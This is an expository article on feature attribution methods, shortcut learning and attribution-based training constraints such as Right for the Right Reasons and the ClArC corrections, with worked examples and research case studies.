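# What post-hoc explanations and attribution constraints in training can change in a model

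## Attributions, training and reliance on the wrong inputs

A feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it counted in one prediction of a machine learning model. The features of a photograph are usually its pixels; those of a medical record might be age, temperature and blood test results. Engineers mostly compute attributions to check a model after training, and they sometimes find that it relies on the wrong input, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to name the animal in front of it. Computing the scores does not change the model. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) therefore uses attributions during training, adding a penalty that grows when the scores are large on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. This penalty may change which inputs the model depends on, or it may change little besides the scores.

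### Training and regularisation

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). Here x = (x₁, …, x_d) is the input and θ stands for the parameters, often millions of numbers, that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from the correct label y, and training searches for the θ that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

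The usual search method is gradient descent. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Usually, more than one set of parameters θ gives a low loss. Suppose that two inputs always have the same value in the training data and that the label is twice that value. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then fits perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2, so (1, 1), (2, 0) and (501, −499) are all equally good. Regularisation adds a term to the loss that favours some solutions over others. The classic version, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* traces to ridge regression in statistics, penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the first pair of weights, 4 for the second and 500,002 for the third, and (1, 1) has the smallest penalty of all the solutions that fit.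 Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the general form as L(θ; X, y) + λ′Ω′(θ), where L is the ordinary loss on the data X with labels y, Ω′ is the penalty and λ′ sets its strength.

Weight decay depends only on the size of the parameters, so it cannot be used to favour x₁ over x₂ when a doctor trusts x₁ more. Ross and colleagues point out that ordinary regularisation does not help when the training data contain a subtle confound. An attribution constraint can put a preference like the doctor's into the loss by replacing Ω′(θ) with a function of the model's attributions.

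### From weights to attributions

Attribution is easiest to see in a linear model. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, score feature i as

Rᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

where x̃ is a reference input, some neutral case against which to explain the prediction. The weight wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to the feature, and it is the same for everyone. The score Rᵢ is the feature's contribution for one particular input. If a model adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score for every year of age, and the reference patient is 50, then age contributes 0.6 for a patient of 80 and nothing for another patient of 50.

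A deep network has no single weight per input, so the simplest substitute is the input gradient, ∂f(x; θ)/∂xᵢ. This derivative is taken with respect to the input, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the parameters. It measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else is held fixed, and one backward pass computes it for all features. Because the gradient is strictly local, it can be zero for a feature that the output depends on, a problem known as saturation.

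Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to get around this. The method draws a straight line from a reference input x′ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input x, averages the input gradient along the line, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

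In practice the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. The resulting scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output between the reference and the input:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). The input gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2), and its entries sum to 5 rather than 6. Integrated gradients assign 2 × ∫3α dα = 3 to the first input and 3 × ∫2α dα = 3 to the second, so the scores sum to the full change of 6.

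Attribution scores depend on the reference. A black reference picture gives black pixels a score of zero whatever their role, while expected gradients, from Erion and colleagues, average over references from the training data. Scores also depend on the method. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), again with reference (0, 0) but with input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from their reference values to their actual ones, and assigns ½ to each input. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local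 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such proofs, notes that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still rests on assumptions.

All of these methods can work post hoc. Letzgus and colleagues define a post-hoc explanation as one that attributes the predictions of an already trained model to the model's inputs. The alternative is to choose a model structure before training that makes the model easy to explain. Post-hoc methods place few demands on the model, but Sundararajan and colleagues stress that when an attribution looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

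### Reliance

A model relies on a feature to the degree that its predictions change when someone alters or removes that feature. Reliance is a fact about the model's behaviour, and an attribution is at best evidence of it. In the example of the minimum, integrated gradients gave x₂ a score of zero, yet the output drops from 1 to 0 if x₂ drops from 3 to 0. The score is calculated correctly, because small changes to x₂ do nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model does not need x₂.

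Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the idea into a number. They scramble a feature by giving each example the value that belongs to another, randomly chosen example. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries any information about the label. Model reliance is then the ratio

MR(f) = expected loss with the feature scrambled / expected loss without scrambling

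A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues introduced the measure to study sets of models that predict about equally well, and their main point is that such models can rely on entirely different inputs. The linear models above are a small example. Both fit the training data perfectly, but scrambling x₂ raises the loss of the model with weights (1, 1) and has no effect on the one with weights (2, 0).

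Neural networks often end up nearer to (2, 0). In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Scrambling the photographs had no effect on the outputs, while scrambling the digits mixed up the outputs for the two classes. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. This is over-reliance on a single input, which means that a model depends so heavily on one feature that it fails when the feature is missing, noisy or misleading.

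The same pattern held in synthetic data where the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the more complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple one. Shah and colleagues designed these data to bring out the effect, and they conjecture that it extends to real data. The amount of data probably matters too. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network moves from simple features to complex ones once it has enough examples for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. Their networks did this on a partly synthetic benchmark.

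Reliance is itself hard to measure. A scrambled or partly blanked image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The result can also depend on the kind of test. For some years researchers widely held that image networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape, based on experiments that forced the network to choose between conflicting cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. It found no inherent bias towards texture and a strong reliance on local shape, though suppression weakens a cue without fully removing it.

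### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Relying on one feature is harmless as long as the feature keeps predicting the label. It can fail to do so after a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Other papers use the terms "spurious correlation" or "Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner for cues.

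Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the mechanism with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule. The usual test could not have exposed the error either, because it sets aside a random part of the same data, where the shortcut also works. The paper also describes a real model that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan,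 and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

Dividing the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, can reveal a model's reliance on the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on the test images overall, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, was only 60.0%. Average-group accuracy is the plain mean of the group accuracies, whereas the overall figure weights each group by its size, so the rare groups hardly affect it.

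### The pneumonia model

The best-known medical case dates from the 1990s. A project in the United States set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described why the project never used them on patients. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had concluded that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was really in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. The researchers were sure that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, though this was an inference, since nobody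 could read it off the networks. They could have repaired the asthma problem. What stopped them was that they had no means of knowing what else the networks had learned. (Ross and colleagues, who open with this case, give the prediction target as readmission to hospital, but it was death.)

Caruana and colleagues then returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more transparent model. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so each feature's contribution can be inspected. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that the earlier study had missed and that the researchers suspect have a similar cause. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above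 a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The transparent model scored 0.857, the best of the five they compared, and logistic regression scored 0.843.

Asthma is a shortcut here, but the shift between the records and the model's intended use is easy to overlook. The patients in the records had already received care, and that treatment made asthma look safe. A model used to decide admissions would be applied before treatment, and could lead to asthma patients being denied the care that had lowered their risk. The AUC could not reveal this problem because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so learning the asthma pattern raised a model's score.

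What the attribution shows, what the model relies on and how well it performs on new data are therefore separate questions. In the transparent model, the first two nearly coincide because the asthma term shows directly how much the risk score changes when asthma is switched on or off. In a neural network they can differ, as they did for the minimum function, so each needs its own test. Performance also depends on which new data one means. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, observes that an insurer estimating deaths among patients who receive the usual care would benefit from using the asthma pattern. The same model, with the same attributions and the same reliance, would be dangerous if a hospital used it to choose which patients to send home.

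## Why explaining a trained model does not change it

The case for constraining attributions starts from a short argument about what explanation can do on its own. Erion and colleagues write a model's attributions as Φ(θ, X), a function of the parameters and the data, and most of the argument follows from that:

1. An attribution depends on the parameters θ and the input x, and computing it leaves θ as it was.
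2. The model's prediction for an input depends only on θ and that input.
3. So the model makes the same prediction for every input after the explanation as before it.

Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and model reliance all come from predictions, so they stay the same too, as does every failure that over-reliance causes.

Computing an attribution leaves θ unchanged, even though attribution and training both often run a backward pass through the network to obtain derivatives. Training then updates the parameters by θ ← θ − η ∂ℓ/∂θ, where η is a small step size, and attribution does not. This argument assumes that the parameters are fixed while the model is in use. Some systems keep learning after deployment, but their parameters change because of the learning, not the attribution.

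The linear model with weights (2, 0) was fitted to data in which the two inputs always agreed. For the input (3, 3) and a reference of zero, the attributions are 6 and 0, which correctly show that the model ignores x₂. If x₁ comes from a sensor that breaks and reports 0, the output drops from 6 to 0 even though x₂ still holds the right value. This happens whether or not anyone has looked at the attributions.

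Ross and colleagues say they developed their method partly because explanation tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal". Erion and colleagues make the same point about image networks, whose attribution maps are often speckled and highlight background pixels that seem unimportant. The speckle may be a sign that the network is fragile. Earlier methods smoothed the map after training, which makes it tidier but does not change the network's behaviour. Erion and colleagues add that smoothing may also make the map less faithful to the network.

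### What the argument leaves open

An explanation leaves the model unchanged, but a person or a program can act on it, for instance by cleaning the data and training again. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats attribution maps as a first step towards correction. Explanations may also help people use an unchanged model better. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists and an AI system looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with attribution maps than with the black-box system alone. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

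The argument gives no reason to stop explaining models, but it means that the value of explanations depends heavily on whether they are good enough to act on. The same is true of attribution constraints. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. If the explanations are poor descriptions, an engineer's changes and a penalty term in training will both be based on bad information.

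Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower features from the test data, which shows that the network relied on them. Input gradients revealed this reliance. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, found only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Ross and colleagues suspect that LIME does especially badly on continuous measurements like these.

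### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in that experiment knew what to look for, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually does not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. They planted an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

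To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to images that the network placed in other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of predictions switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and class. This tests reliance directly, so they knew what a correct explanation should show.

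They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score for pictures, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Two of the four methods were input gradients and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. For the hospital tag in the dog-breed task, the scores were:

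| Maps compared | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Spurious network against normal network, both on images without the tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

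An engineer who suspects the tag and tries an image that contains it will see the tag highlighted. But the explanations highlight the tag almost as strongly for a network that ignores it as for one that relies on it, and plain input gradients highlight it slightly more strongly for the network that ignores it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence in this task that a network relies on it. The difference between the two networks was larger for bone age, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one. None of the methods reliably showed reliance on the blurred background.

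The comparison on images without the tag represents an engineer who suspects nothing and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, since nothing in the maps points to the tag. But three of the methods scored about 0.4, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps did differ for those methods. An engineer normally has no clean version of the network to compare against, though, so the difference may be of little use.

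Their user study is better evidence on this point. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. When the network relied on a spurious signal, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, gave a median below 3. The explanations made people more cautious, but mostly not enough to reject a defective model.

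The study covered only image networks and three families of explanation, and later work has had more success with other methods. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a procedure that searches many explanations for recurring concepts. The audio classifiers had learned four planted shortcuts. The procedure clearly identified three, described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound, and produced no false positives. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images and find patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution does not expose. Four audio shortcuts are a small sample, but the results suggest that looking at one attribution map at a time is part of the problem, and that other post-hoc methods can do better.

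### Same predictions, different attributions

Attributions can also vary for reasons unrelated to what a model relies on. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze all but the final classification layer of pre-trained image networks and trained that layer with one of two standard losses. With cross-entropy, the class probabilities must sum to 1, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then showed the networks grids of several images and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class.

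The choice of loss made a large difference to the attributions. The study computed them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. For a network pre-trained with the DINO method, the share of attribution on the right image was 52% under cross-entropy and 92% under binary cross-entropy. For CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, the share rose from 19% to 51%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between the two losses for the vision transformers in the study.

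Gairola and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how a network trained with cross-entropy turns its class scores into probabilities. If ŷ_c is the score for class c, the probability is

p_c = exp(ŷ_c) / Σₖ exp(ŷₖ)

Adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, because the number cancels in the softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. In a linear final layer, the score for class c is ŷ_c = w_c · a, where a is the output of the frozen part of the model. Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class therefore adds Δw · a to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The cross-entropy loss is also unchanged, so it doesn't determine which of these layers training produces. Gairola and colleagues constructed two such layers, which give the same predictions for every input. The attribution maps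 put 65.7% of the positive attribution on the correct image for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

The two layers compute the same probabilities, so the difference between their maps cannot reflect a difference in reliance. This ambiguity affects methods that work on raw scores or weights, but not gradients of the probabilities, which are the same for both layers. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients of log-probabilities, so a network could not lower their penalty merely by shifting its scores. The grid test is also limited, because it counts all positive attribution on the right image. A map that highlights that image's background can therefore score as well as one that highlights the object.

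### Training that asks only for predictions

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) blame such problems on ordinary training, which optimises for prediction and does nothing to make explanations valid. They are at Guide Labs, which builds an alternative, the language model Steerling-8B. Julius Adebayo is the last author of this paper and the first author of the 2022 study, so the two critiques are not independent.

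They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, which they call agreement, is that the scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the actual change in the output score when the input is altered, for example by removing a word, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies, and ξ is a tolerance. The other condition, validity, is that the model's training included altered inputs of this kind. Otherwise its response to the missing word may only show how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

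Standard methods can violate either condition. An input gradient measures the effect of only tiny changes to a word, but a user normally wants to know the effect of removing it. Under saturation, these effects can differ greatly. Methods that remove the word make a change of the right size, but they replace the word with zeros or random text, which the model may never have seen. Probes have a similar problem. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. It can succeed perfectly even if the network never uses that information.

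Another problem, which Madsen and colleagues call deeper, is that two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input, so the explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. For example, the linear models with weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both output 6 for the input (3, 3), but the attributions are 3 and 3 for the first model and 6 and 0 for the second.

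This objection is easy to overstate, because each pair of scores is correct for its own model and the models do rely on different inputs. But one model's explanation is not a fact about the task, and the next training run may produce a model with a different explanation. The case of the two classification layers was different, because there the attributions disagreed even though the behaviour was the same. Madsen and colleagues propose fixing in advance the list of concepts, the stand-in for a missing word and how contributions add up. Attributions from different runs then refer to the same things, though the scores can still differ.

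Their argument is about guarantees, and they accept that a post-hoc method can succeed in principle. How often such methods fail is an empirical question, and some failures look repairable. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied the distortion that comes from probing a model with parts of its input removed. Instead of retraining the model or changing its architecture, as earlier remedies did, they fitted a simple linear layer to the frozen model's outputs. This matched or beat the earlier remedies on medical images, text and tables, so training is not the only way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The repair improves the explanation but leaves the underlying model unchanged.

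### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws the more radical conclusion that people should use a model they can read directly when a decision matters. Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced the model perfectly, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which.

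Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions might use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend only on those. A flawed explanation also adds work, because engineers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

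The "must be wrong" argument applies best to explanations that are themselves models, like ProPublica's or the ones that LIME fits. An input gradient, by contrast, is an exact property of the network, and the danger is that people read too much into it. Rudin also objects that attribution maps show which part of an image matters but not how the network uses it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a single photograph of a dog.

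Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. In a project Rudin worked on about failures of New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models improved performance far more, because it helped the team find errors in the data. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

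The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without being a perfect copy of the model. Hatherley and colleagues compare post-hoc explanations to the idealised models of science, which are literally false but still help people understand things. They cite a study in which explanations helped users predict how changes to the input would affect a model's output. Predicting these effects is a practical test of understanding, and an explanation can help users pass it without reproducing every step of the computation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, takes a similar view of scientific uses, provided that researchers check the explanations by experiment. This condition matters because Oh also reports a proof that common attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

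This reply is weakest on shortcuts. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations, and they base their case on the other benefits. A second reply is that Rudin's advice may not apply to every problem. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for structured data, but most of the experiments above use networks that classify images.

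Even readable models can need explaining. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that the path through a decision tree can include any number of conditions that the prediction does not need. In a small tree for noughts and crosses, two of the five features are enough to settle the prediction for one position, and a person would struggle to work that out from a larger tree. Readable models still have an advantage, because a program can often compute the minimal set of conditions exactly. They can also learn shortcuts. The transparent pneumonia model learned the same asthma pattern as the older systems, but its makers could see the pattern.

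For tables of meaningful features, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first. For images, sound and text, there is often no interpretable model as accurate as a neural network, which leaves a choice between explaining the network and changing how it learns.

### Studying the training process

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want researchers to pay more attention to how models learn. They describe a trained model as a snapshot of a process, and think it is more informative to ask why the model developed a behaviour than why it gave a particular output. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once looked like a promising way to interpret networks. Later work found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training, which nobody could have learned from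 the finished network alone.

Unlike explanation, fine-tuning does change θ, but they also criticise it when it patches a behaviour whose origin nobody understands. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene during training, and eventually design training to produce the property reliably. They acknowledge the opposing view in AI safety that deployed systems need fixes now, before there is a theory, and they accept that such fixes are often necessary.

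An attribution constraint acts during training, so in their terms it is an intervention. Even if it worked, it would not fully satisfy them, because a training recipe can succeed without anyone knowing why. To understand the result, researchers would also have to explain why the network came to rely on the shortcut and what the penalty changed during training.

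## Using explanations to correct a trained model

An engineer who finds a shortcut in a trained model can act on it. The usual way is a loop of four steps, which *Reveal to Revise* (2023) presents as a life cycle for models:

1. Compute attributions for many examples.
2. Look for a pattern that should not be there, such as a watermark that scores highly in pictures of one class.
3. Intervene on the model or its training data.
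4. Test the model again, and repeat the loop if it still relies on a shortcut.

Only the third step changes the model. The change is always an edit to the network, new training data or more training, and it would usually work just as well if the engineer had guessed the shortcut without computing any attributions. The explanation helps the engineer find where to intervene.

### Finding the shortcut with SpRAy

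In the PASCAL VOC 2007 photo dataset, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a small tag naming their source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses very accurately, and found that its attribution maps highlighted the tag. They edited pictures to confirm that the classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network for the same task.

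Nobody can look through thousands of maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. It first computes a map hᵢ for every image, usually at reduced size, and then measures how similar each pair is, for example by

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how fast it falls. SpRAy keeps only the links between near neighbours, which gives a graph that connects similar maps. It then computes the eigenvectors of the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix D contains each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues take almost the same value on strongly connected maps, so they give each map a few coordinates that make groups easier to separate. A person plots the maps in these coordinates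 and inspects the clusters.

SpRAy found four clusters for the horse classifier. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and the other two contained the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that made the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

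However, a cluster is only a candidate for a shortcut. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by scoring how cleanly the clusters in each class separate. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good examples, and the shortcut, bare male upper bodies, came third. A person therefore still had to decide which clusters were a problem. SpRAy can also miss a shortcut. In a test with handwritten digits, some of the eights in the training data were coloured, so the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but the clusters did not reveal this.

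### Deleting the shortcut and retraining

The simplest intervention is to delete the unwanted feature (in a table, a column) and retrain. Deleting x₁ from the data behind the linear model with weights (2, 0) forces training to use x₂, which gets a weight of 2. The new model still works if the sensor for x₁ breaks but fails if the one for x₂ does, so the over-reliance has moved to x₂. If another column is nearly a copy of the deleted one, the retrained model can also learn the same shortcut from it.

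A watermark in a photograph can't be removed by deleting a column, as a feature in tabular data can. An engineer can discard every affected image, but Anders and colleagues note that this also discards any useful features in those images, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that training a large network from scratch is expensive. Cutting a region out of every image may cause new problems. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) identifies skull-stripping, which removes everything except the brain from a head scan, as a cause of shortcut learning.

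The opposite approach is to add the shortcut to all classes, so that it no longer predicts any of them. Anders and colleagues call this augmentative class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC. They trained networks on digits with 20% of one class coloured. The networks all reached about 99% accuracy on similar test data, but when every test digit was coloured, some fell to about 10%. After further training with 20% of every class coloured, the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. On ImageNet, accuracy on altered images improved clearly for Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, but hardly at all for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

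### P-ClArC: projecting the shortcut out

Some shortcuts, such as the brightness of a whole X-ray, are hard to cut out of an image. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) works on the network's internal activations instead. It splits the network at some layer into a first part, which turns an image x into activations a(x), and a second part f̃, which turns those activations into a prediction. The method assumes that adding the shortcut to an image moves the activations in a fixed direction v.

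To estimate v, an engineer compares the activations of images with and without the shortcut. These images should come from the same class, since otherwise v would also capture the genuine features that distinguish the classes. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and used its weights as v. But the direction that best separates two sets isn't necessarily the direction from one to the other. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) instead used the covariance between the activations and a label that marks the shortcut. They checked both estimates by adding a known artefact to images and recording how the activations changed. The covariance direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifier directions. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), networks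 corrected with directions of this kind were also less sensitive to plasters, rulers and skin markings in pictures of skin lesions.

P-ClArC then inserts an extra layer that replaces the activations a by

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the images without the shortcut. The first term removes the part of a that lies along v, and the second puts a standard amount back. Suppose that there are two activations, a = (4, 5), that the shortcut direction is v = (0, 1), and that clean images average z = (2, 1). The layer turns (4, 5) into (4, 1). If the rest of the network computes a₁ + 2a₂, its output drops from 14 to 6, and it will be a₁ + 2 for every image from now on. The original weights are still there, but the second activation no longer has any effect.

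This edit needs no training, so it takes little compute. Anders and colleagues say that it suppresses the shortcut rather than unlearning it, because the network has no opportunity to adapt. It also depends on everything useful lying at right angles to v. That held well enough in one of Dreyer and colleagues' tests, on hand X-rays in which brightness was the shortcut. Accuracy on brightened images rose from 49.8% to 77.4%, with no loss on normal ones. In another test, where the shortcut was a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, the projection reduced one network's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

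P-ClArC applies the same projection to every image, whatever its class, so it can remove a feature that another class needs. When Dreyer and colleagues suppressed a timestamp that networks had used to recognise a fish, accuracy also fell for classes that depend on similar features, such as "digital clock". *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) tries to limit this damage by first selecting which artefacts to suppress for each input, then applying the projection only to those.

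### RR-ClArC: penalising sensitivity to the shortcut

Dreyer and colleagues' own method, Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC, trains the network further with an additional term in the loss:

L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · v)²

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and λ is the penalty weight. The gradient ∇ₐf̃ measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, and its product with v measures how the output responds to a small increase in the shortcut. In the example above, the gradient is (1, 2) and its product with v is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the weight on the second activation, and can adjust other weights to make up for the lost information. RR-ClArC is an attribution constraint on the internal activations of a model that has already been trained, whereas Ross and colleagues penalise attributions to the inputs from the start of training.

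The layers that compute a(x) must stay frozen, because otherwise the network could start to represent the shortcut along a different direction, where the penalty would not detect it. The penalty can also be limited to selected classes. When Dreyer and colleagues applied it only to the fish class, the related classes kept their accuracy.

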